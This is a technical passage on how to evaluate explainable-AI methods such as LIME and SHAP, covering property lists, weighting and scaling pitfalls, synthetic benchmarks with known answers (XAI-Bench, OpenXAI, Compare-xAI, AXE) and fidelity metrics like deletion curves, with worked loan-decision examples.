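Published lists help a tester notice a property they have forgotten. Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties from conceptual writing about good explanations, merged those that overlapped, and used them to sort the tests in 361 papers. They group the properties like this:

- **Content:** correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others) and covariate complexity (whether people can understand the features it uses).
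- **Presentation:** compactness, composition (the format) and confidence (whether it includes probabilities).
- **User:** context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (fit with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can interact with it).

Dembinsky and colleagues compared this list with several others and kept only properties that can be scored without human participants. They ended up with seven: parsimony (brevity), plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They also reviewed 1,459 publications, kept the 362 that proposed an original metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups are designed to measure fidelity directly, twelve plausibility and only one efficiency.

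Those counts are a poor guide to importance. Efficiency needs few metrics because anyone can time a program, while researchers have not agreed on how to measure fidelity. A tester who took one metric from every group and averaged the results would still unintentionally give fidelity about eighteen times the weight of run time.

Canha, whose 2022 comparison on heart-disease data used ten properties, later developed a larger framework with colleagues. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) separates properties that need studies with people from those that a formula can score, and gives formal definitions for the second kind. It arranges 24 properties in 11 categories, and the researchers tried it on LIME and SHAP.

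The lists differ on a few properties. Nauta and colleagues leave out run time because it doesn't affect the quality of an explanation, while the other two lists include it. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out controllability because testing it requires users, but the 2025 framework includes interactivity. A hospital that needs explanations during a consultation should score run time whichever list it starts from.

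### One word, several properties

Inconsistent naming causes more trouble than the choice of property list. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) treats fidelity, faithfulness, correctness and truthfulness as names for one property, but its description of the 2025 framework lists truthfulness and fidelity separately. The table shows the conflicts in terminology most likely to mislead someone comparing two benchmarks.

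| Name | One meaning | Another meaning or name |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's reasoning, correctly and completely | A surrogate model gives the same outputs as the black box |
| Faithfulness | Usually the same as correctness | Sometimes all of fidelity, including completeness |
| Correctness | What the explanation states about the model is true | Also called fidelity, faithfulness or truthfulness; not the model's own accuracy |
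| Completeness | The explanation covers all of the model's behaviour | The explanation's outputs agree with the model's; or feature scores add up to the gap from a baseline |
| Consistency | The same input gets the same explanation every time | Different models trained on the same data get similar explanations |
| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations; also called continuity or robustness | Repeated runs on one input give similar explanations |
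| Coverage | The method can explain every case | One explanation, such as a rule, applies to many cases |
| Complexity | The length of the explanation | As "algorithmic complexity", the time needed to compute it |

Ana's refusal illustrates the difference between correctness and completeness. "Your debt lowered your score" is correct but incomplete, because her income lowered it too. "Your income, debt and postcode lowered your score" covers everything the model uses but is partly false, because the model doesn't use postcodes.

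Agreement with the model's outputs is another separate property. Suppose that in the bank's records everyone with a high income has a degree and nobody else does. A surrogate that used degrees instead of income could match the model on every record while giving the wrong reason for half of what the model does. The surrogate would still get a perfect score for "fidelity" on a benchmark that measured only this agreement.

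Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness into fidelity, arguing that the two are hard to measure separately and that failing on either misrepresents the model. Merging them is reasonable for sorting hundreds of metrics. But a tester whose users will see shortened explanations should probably keep the two properties separate, because shortening an explanation makes it less complete and can leave every remaining statement correct.

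### Properties that pull against each other

Brevity and completeness conflict most directly. If a model has twenty features and each lowers an applicant's score by 0.02, an explanation that lists three of them accounts for 0.06 of a 0.40 drop, or 15%. Listing all twenty accounts for the whole drop, but few applicants would read the list. Nauta and colleagues say that completeness must be balanced against compactness. The right balance depends on the reader, since the engineer would want all twenty features.

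Stability can conflict with fidelity when the model's output changes abruptly. Among applicants who owe £12,000, the bank's model gives 0.20 to someone earning £34,900 and 0.70 to someone earning £35,100. A faithful explanation has to differ between these two people, so a metric that penalises any change would wrongly penalise it. Nauta and colleagues avoid this by requiring similar explanations only where the model's response is nearly identical.

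For rules, fidelity conflicts with coverage, meaning how many cases one rule applies to. "If income is under £35,000, the bank refuses" applies to half of the applicants but is right for only half of those. Adding "and debt is £10,000 or more" makes the rule right every time, but it then applies to only a quarter of applicants. When a method relies on random sampling, more stable explanations also take longer to compute, since halving the random spread requires about four times as many samples.

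Because of these conflicts, a useless method can score very well on a badly chosen list of properties. A program that always answered "income" would be brief, fast and perfectly stable, and would have an answer for every applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues give similar examples and conclude that fidelity has to come first, followed by consistency and continuity, then brevity and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They add that the order depends on the use. For the bank, coverage is more than a bonus because every refused applicant is owed a reason.

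### How the weights pick the winner

When each method has several scores, evaluators usually pick a winner by taking a weighted sum. For example, method A might score 0.9 for fidelity and 0.6 for stability, while method B scores 0.8 and 0.95.

| Weights (fidelity, stability) | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | B |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | A |

Both choices look reasonable. Equal weights seem neutral, and 0.8 for fidelity follows from the common view that fidelity matters most, so someone who has already seen the scores can make either method win and give a plausible reason for the weights. Even an honest tester is at risk, because an argument for a set of weights tends to sound better when the weights favour the method the tester expected to win. Testers should therefore fix the weights before running any method.

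A tester can even give fidelity a weight of 0.8 by accident. If a benchmark gives equal weight to fidelity, faithfulness, correctness, truthfulness and stability, and the first four measure the same thing, then fidelity effectively has a weight of 0.8 and A wins.

The scaling also needs to be fixed before the test, because it can change which method wins even when the weights stay the same. With weights of 0.7 for fidelity and 0.3 for stability, B wins by 0.845 to 0.81 on the original scores. Many testers first rescale each property so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A then gets 1 for fidelity and 0 for stability, B gets the reverse, and A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Adding a poor method C, with a fidelity of 0.2 and a stability of 0.6, raises B's rescaled fidelity from 0 to 0.86. B then wins by 0.9 to 0.7, although the original scores of A and B haven't changed.

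The plan should name the properties, the metric for each, the scaling, the weights and the explanation methods to be tested. It can also set minimum scores, because in a weighted sum a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a method with a fidelity of 0.2 and a stability of 1 gets 0.6, the same as a method that scores 0.6 on both. A minimum fidelity of 0.5 would exclude the first method.

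After the test, the tester can report the weight at which the winner changes. Without rescaling, A beats B only if fidelity has more than 78% of the weight. This is more useful than either total because readers who disagree with the chosen weights can see whether their own would change the result. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine metrics, and few metrics with a clear threshold for a good score. They recommend comparing methods with a random or naive explanation, which at least shows whether a method scores better than guessing.

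### Ten ranking formulas

The 2025 multi-criteria study offers a more elaborate way to choose a winner. Its tool starts from 113 post-hoc methods with available code and filters them by criteria such as the type of data and model. The user then supplies each remaining method's scores and sets the weights in one of three ways:

1. Rate each metric's importance from 1 to 10.
2. Compare the metrics in pairs. The study recommends at most nine metrics, which already means 36 comparisons.
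3. Let a formula called CRITIC calculate the weights from the scores. A metric gets more weight if the methods' scores on it vary a lot and if it correlates little with the other metrics.

CRITIC removes personal judgement, but its weights reflect the spread of the scores, not what the user needs. The tester can fix only the formula in advance, and adding another method may change the weights.

Ten formulas then rank the methods using the same table of scores. The tool merges their rankings with a Borda count, which for three methods gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. This reduces the chance that the winner depends on one formula's quirks, but the ten rankings aren't independent evidence because all the formulas use the same scores and weights.

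Finally, the tool changes the weights and checks whether the winner stays the same. The study's first example compared LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (a method that highlights regions of an image) on a model that detects hateful memes. LIME came first in 98.5% of the tests with changed weights. In the second example, a version of SHAP for tree-based models came first in 94.3%.

The 98.5% is weaker evidence than it seems. The scores came from 70 people aged 18 to 22, who rated the explanations for understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and satisfaction. No metric measured fidelity, and reweighting the five ratings cannot correct for that omission.

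The test of the weights is also weaker than it looks. As printed, its formula adds the same number, between −0.40 and 0.40, to every weight and then rescales them to add up to 1. Equal weights therefore stay equal. If fidelity has a weight of 0.8 and stability 0.2, adding 0.40 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33, and no positive number can make stability count for more than fidelity. Subtracting 0.40 gives 2 and −1, which would reward a method for being unstable. Trying a grid of weights from 0 to 1 would be simpler and cover the cases that matter.

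### The Trust Score

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a single number, the Trust Score:

$$T(x)=\alpha R(x)+\beta F(x),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

Robustness, $R$, is high when an explanation changes little after someone adds random noise to the input. Fidelity, $F$, is measured by replacing the features that the explanation ranks highest with their average values. Both weights are 0.5 by default. The researchers suggest giving more weight to fidelity for a regulator and more to robustness for non-technical staff, so the tester has to state a priority when using the score.

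They tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features. On a neural network, LIME beat SHAP by 0.812 to 0.729. The separate scores tell a different story, because the fidelity formula runs backwards. For the top $k$ features it is

$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the input after the replacement and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If replacing the supposedly important features leaves the output unchanged, the fraction is 0 and the fidelity is a perfect 1. The paper's text describes the opposite, with a score near 1 meaning that the output shifts noticeably.

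| Neural network | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.694 | 0.738 |
| Fidelity as calculated | 0.764 | 0.885 |
| Trust Score | 0.729 | 0.812 |
| Average relative change in output after replacing the top three features | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| Trust Score with fidelity reversed | 0.465 | 0.427 |

SHAP's top three features mattered about ten times as much to the network as LIME's. With $1-F$ in place of $F$, SHAP wins whenever fidelity has more than about 27% of the weight, including at equal weights. LIME leads on both properties in the original scores, so no choice of weights would have exposed the mistake.

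The total also hides a problem with robustness. SHAP had the highest robustness of any pairing, 0.978, on XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, but for some cases it gave every feature a score of zero. An explanation that stays all-zero after the input changes is perfectly robust by this formula, and the researchers had to add a small constant to each feature's score to make the calculation work. Ralinirina and colleagues report the all-zero explanations and treat them as a warning about overconfident models, but someone who saw only the Trust Score of 0.799 would have no reason to suspect them.

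Readers can find both problems because the paper gives the separate scores alongside the totals. The *Compare-xAI* benchmark, by Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, builds this in by reporting results at three levels of detail, for researchers, practitioners and lay people.

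## Choosing data, models and known answers

After setting the properties and weights, the tester chooses data and a model to run the explanation methods on. This choice determines whether the tester can show that an explanation is wrong, or only that two explanations differ.

### Three designs

In the first design, the tester invents the data. A program could generate 5,000 loan applicants and approve those whose income and debt satisfy a formula that ignores postcode. The tester then trains a model on these records and gives a lower score to any explanation that attributes a decision to postcode. Synthetic data let the tester change one thing at a time, such as the number of features or the correlation between them. The weakness is that the model may learn something other than the formula, and an explanation should describe the model.

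A white-box check avoids this problem. The tester takes a model simple enough to read, such as a linear formula, and explains it as if it were a black box. The known answer then comes from the model. But the tester still has to define the correct score for each feature, and even a linear formula has several candidates, such as the weight alone or the weight times the feature's distance from its average. Success on a simple formula is also weak evidence that an explanation method will work on a large neural network, though failure is a reason to doubt it.

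Testing on real data with an ordinary trained model is closest to actual use, but there is no known answer to check explanations against. The tester can still alter features and watch the output, or measure stability, coverage and run time. These tests can expose a bad explanation but cannot confirm a correct one.

### XAI-Bench

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a collection of synthetic datasets with five metrics. In the main experiments, the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation, $\rho$. The labels come from linear, piecewise or other nonlinear formulas.

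Since the distribution is known, the benchmark can calculate what values a feature is likely to have given the others. With two features,

$$X_1\mid X_2=x\;\sim\;N(\rho x,\;1-\rho^2)$$

If $\rho=0.99$ and $x_2=2$, then $x_1$ has an expected value of about 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.14. LIME and the usual version of SHAP can create an altered input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$, where $x_1$ is 14 standard deviations from its expected value. Real datasets rarely contain enough similar cases to make this calculation reliable.

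Liu and colleagues compared seven methods and a random baseline, with ten trials each. The table gives some of their results for a neural network at $\rho=0.5$. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlation between features. MAPLE combines a local linear model with an ensemble of decision trees, and breakDown picks features one after another by their effect on the output.

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Fidelity, changing one feature at a time | Monotonicity (a check on feature order) |
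|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |

BreakDown ranks last in the first column and first in the third. The third column is weak evidence about any method, though, because random scores get 0.525 and the best method gets only 0.562. Without the random baseline, a reader might mistake 0.562 for a moderately good score.

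SHAPR leads in the first column partly because of how the exact Shapley values are defined here. They are computed by filling in missing features with values consistent with the known ones, which SHAPR is designed to do and ordinary SHAP is not. XAI-Bench can also treat the features as independent, which Liu and colleagues consider better for explaining why a model refused a loan. The tester has to choose between the two definitions before scoring any method.

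Fidelity generally fell as the correlation between features rose. On linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 when features were independent, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at $\rho=0.99$. Part of this drop probably comes from the metric, which compares the explanation with the expected change in output when one feature is redrawn given the others. Suppose the model is $x_1+x_2$ and the case is (2, 1.9). With independent features, the expected changes are 2 and 1.9. At $\rho=0.99$, each feature almost determines the other, so the changes shrink to 0.12 and 0.08. The first feature now looks 1.5 times as important as the second, although the model is the same. A method that still reported 2 and 1.9 would therefore score lower.

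XAI-Bench can also imitate a real dataset. For wine quality, Liu and colleagues measured the correlations among 11 features, generated artificial wines with the same correlations, and labelled each one according to the most similar real wines. With a decision tree trained on this data, SHAP scored 0.534 for one-feature fidelity, LIME 0.368 and MAPLE 0.034. MAPLE scored 0.478 with the neural network, so a tester who plans to use decision trees shouldn't rely on results from neural networks.

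Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on XAI-Bench. Only the abstract of their conference paper is available, and it gives findings without scores. MAPLE beat the Shapley-based methods when features were highly correlated, and correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME.

In one study, exact methods were infeasible beyond ten features. Even ten features form 1,024 feature sets, so averaging 1,000 model runs per set for each of 1,000 cases would take about a billion runs.

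### OpenXAI

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) argue that XAI-Bench can mark correct explanations as wrong. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model could use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly named C and D would be marked wrong, because the known answer is A and B.

Their data generator tries to prevent this:

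1. Create well-separated clusters of cases, with independent features inside each cluster.
2. For each cluster, choose at random which features count and how much weight each one has.
3. Calculate the labels from the weighted features that count.
4. Use the list of features that count as the known answer for every case in the cluster.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on this data will follow the known answers. But independent features suit LIME and SHAP, so the generator cannot reveal the failures that XAI-Bench found when features were correlated.

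OpenXAI also includes seven real datasets, ranging from 768 diabetes records to 102,209 credit records. It supplies a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network for every dataset, so different research groups can explain exactly the same model. Anyone can submit a new method to its public leaderboards. Its eleven metrics cover fidelity and stability, and it also compares scores between groups such as men and women.

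For logistic regression, the benchmark uses the model's coefficients as the known answer. On HELOC, a set of 9,871 home-equity credit records, the scores for naming the right top features were:

| Method | Share of top features that match |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 |
| SHAP | 0.195 |
| Random | 0.149 |

SHAP seems hardly better than guessing, while plain gradients get the top features right by definition when the known answer is the coefficients of a logistic regression. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and in logistic regression these slopes are the coefficients multiplied by a single positive number.

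SHAP measures how far each feature moves a prediction from the average, rather than the size of the feature's coefficient. Suppose two features have coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and an applicant is 0.1 above average on the first and 2 above average on the second. The Shapley values for the linear part of the model are 0.07 and 0.60, so SHAP would rank the second feature first. It would get a poor score on a benchmark that treats the coefficients as the right answer, even if it calculated both values correctly.

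SHAP also did badly on a metric that doesn't rely on a known answer. The metric measures how far the output moves after small changes to the top features. SHAP scored 0.045, against 0.076 for plain gradients and 0.039 for random scores. This is better evidence against using SHAP to find the features the output is most sensitive to near a given input, but small changes also favour methods that measure slopes, such as gradients.

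### Compare-xAI

Each functional test in Belaid and colleagues' Compare-xAI consists of a dataset, a model and a pattern that the explanation should show, rather than exact scores it should match. In one test, the model returns 80 for a patient with both a cough and a fever, and 0 for everyone else. The two symptoms affect the output equally, so a method passes if it gives them nearly equal scores, whatever those scores are. In another test, a cough adds an extra 10 to the output, so it must rank higher than fever. This approach suits comparisons between methods that define importance differently.

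Belaid and colleagues took their tests from earlier papers. They wanted each test to cover a single requirement and left out tests where opposite explanations could both be correct. They ran every method once with its default settings, to imitate a data scientist who doesn't tune or repeat anything.

The published version compares 13 methods on 11 tests of fidelity, fragility (resistance to deliberate deception), stability and performance under stress, such as many features. In an earlier version with 22 tests, no method passed every test, and half of the methods scored between 0.70 and 0.85 overall. The median method clearly failed 17.6% of its tests and partly failed another 38.7%.

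A pattern can be too easy to satisfy. A method that gave every feature an importance score of zero would pass the first cough-and-fever test. Another test can penalize a faithful explanation. It uses two features that are exact copies, and a method gets 1 for giving all the importance to one copy and 0 for dividing it equally. If the trained model relied equally on both copies, the most faithful explanation would get 0.

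### Additive explanations of additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, object to using coefficients as the known answer for LIME and SHAP. They instead explain models that are sums, such as $F(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2,x_3)$, and use the contribution of each part as the known answer. Their comparison has four steps:

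1. Calculate what each part of the model contributes for the case.
2. Convert the explanation into contributions. For LIME and MAPLE, multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. For SHAP, add back the average contribution, because SHAP measures from the average.
3. Link every part of the model to every part of the explanation that shares a feature with it, and put linked parts in one group. If a smaller exact match exists inside a group, use that.
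4. Add up the contributions in each group and compare the totals.

Suppose $f_1$ contributes 2 and $f_2$ contributes 5, while a method gives the three features 1.8, 3 and 1.5. Because $f_2$ uses both the second and third features, we add their values and compare (1.8, 4.5) with (2, 5). Both totals are 10% too small, so the cosine distance, which ignores overall size, is 0. The Euclidean distance is 0.54.

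Grouping can hide errors. If the method had given the second and third features 10 and −5.5, their total would still be 4.5. When overlapping interactions connect all the features, it may be possible to check only the overall total.

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 synthetic models. Every method's errors grew as the models gained features and interactions, and as each interaction involved more features. LIME failed to explain a substantial portion of the models. With many features, it succeeded only on the simpler ones, so its average error appeared to improve as the number of features rose. A tester should therefore report the number of failures next to the average, or score the methods only on models that all of them could explain.

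The researchers also trained additive models on three real tabular datasets. SHAP's average cosine distance from the known answer was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. The researchers conclude that additive explanation methods fail to explain even additive models accurately in many settings, and that nobody should expect better results on typical neural networks.

The way the study converts each method's output into contributions could explain part of the gap between SHAP and LIME. When the model is a sum, the exact Shapley values in each group add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and step 2 adds the average back, so any remaining error must come from estimation. LIME's conversion can introduce an error even when the slope is exact. If $f_1=x_1^2$ and $x_1=3$, the contribution is 9, but the slope is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18. The study is therefore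 good evidence that the SHAP software calculates Shapley values accurately for these models, but weaker evidence that LIME's slopes are wrong.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, obtain a known answer for each case from a trained neural network. They divide each feature's range into 100 steps, lower one feature by one step, and record the change in output:

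$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\text{ with feature }j\text{ one step lower})$$

This answer describes the model even if the model's predictions are inaccurate, and the altered cases stay on the grid that supplied the training data. With three features, plain gradients scored 0.980 for similarity to the known answer, where 1 is perfect. LORE, a rule-based method, scored 0.784, Kernel SHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560. The top-scoring method again had an advantage, because the change over such a small step is almost exactly the gradient times the step size.

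SHAPR, plain gradients and SHAP each performed best when the known answer matched their definition of a feature's effect. A tester should therefore state the question that the known answer addresses, such as "how much does the output change if income falls slightly?"

### AXE and the case against ideal explanations

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, want to stop scoring explanations against an ideal one. They propose three principles:

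- **Local contextualization:** a metric should not always favour the same explanation for different cases.
- **Model relativism:** a metric should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** an explanation's score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

OpenXAI breaks the first principle because it uses coefficients as the ideal explanation, which makes that explanation the same for every case. Rawal and colleagues also criticise metrics that check only the order and signs of feature scores. These metrics cannot distinguish a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with 0.99 and 0.98, even though the second feature hardly matters in the first model.

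*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. Someone choosing between these models needs explanations that reveal those differences, so a metric that rewards the same explanation for all of them is unhelpful. The follow-up adds this argument but reuses the 2025 experiment.

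Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are closest to the present case on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict its output for the present case.
4. Repeat this for every case and report the share of correct predictions.

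If an explanation of Ana's refusal includes only income, her nearest neighbours are other people with low incomes. The bank accepts half of them and refuses half, so predicting her result from theirs is no better than chance. If the explanation includes both income and debt, her nearest neighbours are all people the bank refused, and the prediction is correct.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that used race or gender to make decisions but were built to make LIME or SHAP attribute those decisions to an irrelevant feature. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones for all ten models. Two other metrics measure how far the output moves when the tester changes the features that an explanation identifies as important (PGI) or unimportant (PGU). They failed on three and seven of the ten models.

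PGI did worse than its three failures show, because to pass it only had to score the correct explanation above the planted false ones, not above explanations naming other features. On one criminal-justice model that PGI passed, the correct explanation scored 0.006, while explanations naming other features averaged 0.067.

This is strong evidence that AXE can catch this kind of deception. But the researchers could count successes only because they knew which feature each model used, so the evidence for AXE itself depends on known answers.

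AXE also measures which features predict the output, and these may not be the features the model uses. When degrees coincide exactly with high incomes, as in the earlier surrogate example, an explanation that names degrees gets the same AXE score as one that names income. A white-box check would detect the mistake. Once the top features are selected, the size of their scores doesn't affect AXE, so an explanation with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 gets the same result as one with scores of 0.99 and 0.98. Rawal and colleagues criticise much the same insensitivity in other metrics.

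Their principles are sound objections to using one fixed answer and to comparing only ranks and signs, but a benchmark with known answers doesn't have to do either. Carmichael and Scheirer use contributions that change with the case and the model, and a Euclidean distance accounts for their size.

*EXACT (2024)*, which proposes another benchmark platform, argues that methods should first produce consistently correct explanations on data with known properties, and that other qualities can come later. This order is sensible for developing a method, as long as the tester confirms that the model has learned those properties. AXE is more useful afterwards, as an additional check on real data with no known answer.

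### Setting up the comparison

A tester can start with independent features, then repeat the comparison with correlations like those in the real data, using the method XAI-Bench applied to wine data. The two sets of results should stay separate, because averaging them could hide that a method works well on independent features but fails on correlated ones.

How accurate the model needs to be depends on where the known answer comes from. If it comes from the formula behind the data, the model has to have learned that formula, and high accuracy alone doesn't prove that it has. The tester can check this by changing only features that the formula ignores. If the output changes, the known answer is wrong for this model. If the known answer comes from the model itself, low accuracy doesn't invalidate it, although few people need explanations of a model too inaccurate to use.

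Agarwal and colleagues used the first 1,000 test cases in each dataset. A random sample is safer because a file may be sorted by date or outcome. If a bank refuses 5% of applicants, 1,000 random cases will include about 50 refusals, so a tester interested in refusals should sample more of them and report the explanation scores for refusals separately.

The number of cases also limits how small a difference the test can detect. In the experiment by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Kernel SHAP beat LIME by 0.041, but the standard deviations of the scores across cases were 0.229 and 0.269. With 100 independent cases per method, the standard error of the difference would be 0.035, nearly as large as the difference. With 10,000 cases, it would be 0.0035. Running both methods on the same cases and comparing them case by case usually reduces the error further.

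Even with many test cases, an evaluation should be repeated with several random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. A new seed can change the synthetic data, the trained model and the samples drawn inside LIME or SHAP. Alkhonini and Fkih also conclude that a reliable evaluation needs several seeds. If scores have a standard deviation $s$ between independent runs and two methods' mean scores differ by $g$, each method needs about $8s^2/g^2$ runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

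In one XAI-Bench comparison that retrains the model after removing features, SHAPR beat SHAP by 0.465 to 0.455, with a standard deviation of 0.054 for both. Confirming a difference that small would take about 230 runs of each method. The ten runs that Liu and colleagues made are enough to show SHAPR's lead of 0.12 in matching exact Shapley values, where the standard deviations are at most 0.023.

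## Measuring fidelity

Most real models come without a known answer, so a tester measures an explanation's fidelity by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Researchers have devised several formulas for this, and two of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even for a model as simple as

$$f=0.6a+0.3b+0.1c$$

The output is 1 for the input (1, 1, 1), and "deleting" a feature means setting it to 0. Deleting $a$ lowers the output by 0.6, deleting $b$ by 0.3, and deleting $c$ by 0.1. Explanation A gives the features scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, exactly double the actual drops. Explanation B gives them scores of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, which are closer to the actual drops but rank $b$ first.

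One metric deletes the feature with the highest score and measures the drop. For A that feature is $a$ and the drop is 0.6. For B it is $b$ and the drop is only 0.3, so A wins. Another metric takes the mean squared error between each score and the drop it should match:

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2}{3}=0.153,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{0.2^2+0.15^2+0.05^2}{3}=0.022$$

Now B does better, with about a seventh of A's error. Both metrics are valid. A is more useful for finding out which feature matters most, and B for finding out how far the output would move. If a benchmark reports either number only as "fidelity", readers can't tell which of these it measured.

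### Agreement between the surrogate and the model

LIME and similar methods produce a surrogate model, so a tester can run the surrogate and the original model on the same inputs and compare their outputs. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) calls this external correctness and distinguishes it from internal correctness, which is whether the explanation identifies the features that the original model uses.

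Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines the disagreement as

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(X)-f(X))^2\bigr]$$

where $g$ is the surrogate, $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs on which the tester compares them. It's hard to tell whether a raw error such as 0.05 is good, so Burger also compares it with the error of a simple reference predictor $r$:

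$$\mathrm{TMS}=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse.

A and B can also serve as surrogates, predicting each output by subtracting the missing feature's score from the original output of 1. On the three inputs with one feature deleted, their errors are the disagreements calculated above, 0.153 for A and 0.022 for B. A reference that always predicts 1, as if no feature mattered, also has an error of 0.153, so A has a skill of 0 and B a skill of 0.86. A ranks the features perfectly, but its predictions are no more accurate than those of an explanation that scores every feature zero.

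The result depends heavily on $\mu$. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 locations near the boundary between them, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The squared disagreement averaged 0.054 over all test inputs and 0.109 over those within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. The overall average was lower because only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close. Compared with a constant prediction, the surrogates' skill was 0.74 overall but 0.26 near the point. The gap may be smaller away from the boundary, where a simple surrogate faces an easier test. A tester can easily report the error near the explained point alongside the average.

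Good agreement also doesn't show that the surrogate's coefficients are right. In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in a census dataset. He ran LIME's fitting procedure twice for each person, once on real records similar to theirs and once on the same records with every column shuffled independently. Disagreement between the surrogate and the forest on held-out neighbours rose only from 0.00642 to 0.00656, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed for 20% of the people.

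### Removing the top features

Many explanations consist of feature scores without a surrogate that can make predictions. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that researchers commonly tested local explanations by removing or altering features. Two simple versions, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, are comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

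$$\mathrm{Comp}_k=f(x)-f(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ features})$$

$$\mathrm{Suff}_k=f(x)-f(x\text{ with only its top }k\text{ features})$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the features it identifies as important should lower the model's output. Its sufficiency score should be low, since those features alone should nearly reproduce the original output.

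Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a high income or low debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only income gets a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst result, because the applicant would still get the loan without the high income. It also gets a sufficiency of 0, the best result, because a high income is enough. Someone who saw only one score would reach the wrong conclusion about the explanation.

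Both scores also depend on $k$. With $k=2$, A and B both select $a$ and $b$, so they tie. The differences tend to disappear as $k$ grows, because almost every feature is gone regardless of the order. On the malnutrition network that Ralinirina and colleagues explained, SHAP had a tenfold lead over LIME after three replacements, but after 82 the output had changed by an average of 26.5% for SHAP and 26.6% for LIME.

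### Deletion and insertion curves

A curve avoids the need to choose one $k$. The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised for images in 2018, removes features one at a time from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. If the outputs are $y_0,y_1,\dots,y_n$, the area under the curve is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{y_{j-1}+y_j}{2}$$

With a good order, the output falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. A's curve runs through 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.33, while B's runs through 1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.43. The insertion test starts with all features deleted and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better.

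As features are deleted, an image classifier's output usually falls from near 1 to near 0. A house-price model's output can start and end at any value, and it can rise as well as fall in between. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) therefore measures the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. When the model is a sum of single-feature effects, a random feature order scores zero on average, which makes this measure easier to interpret than the raw area under the curve.

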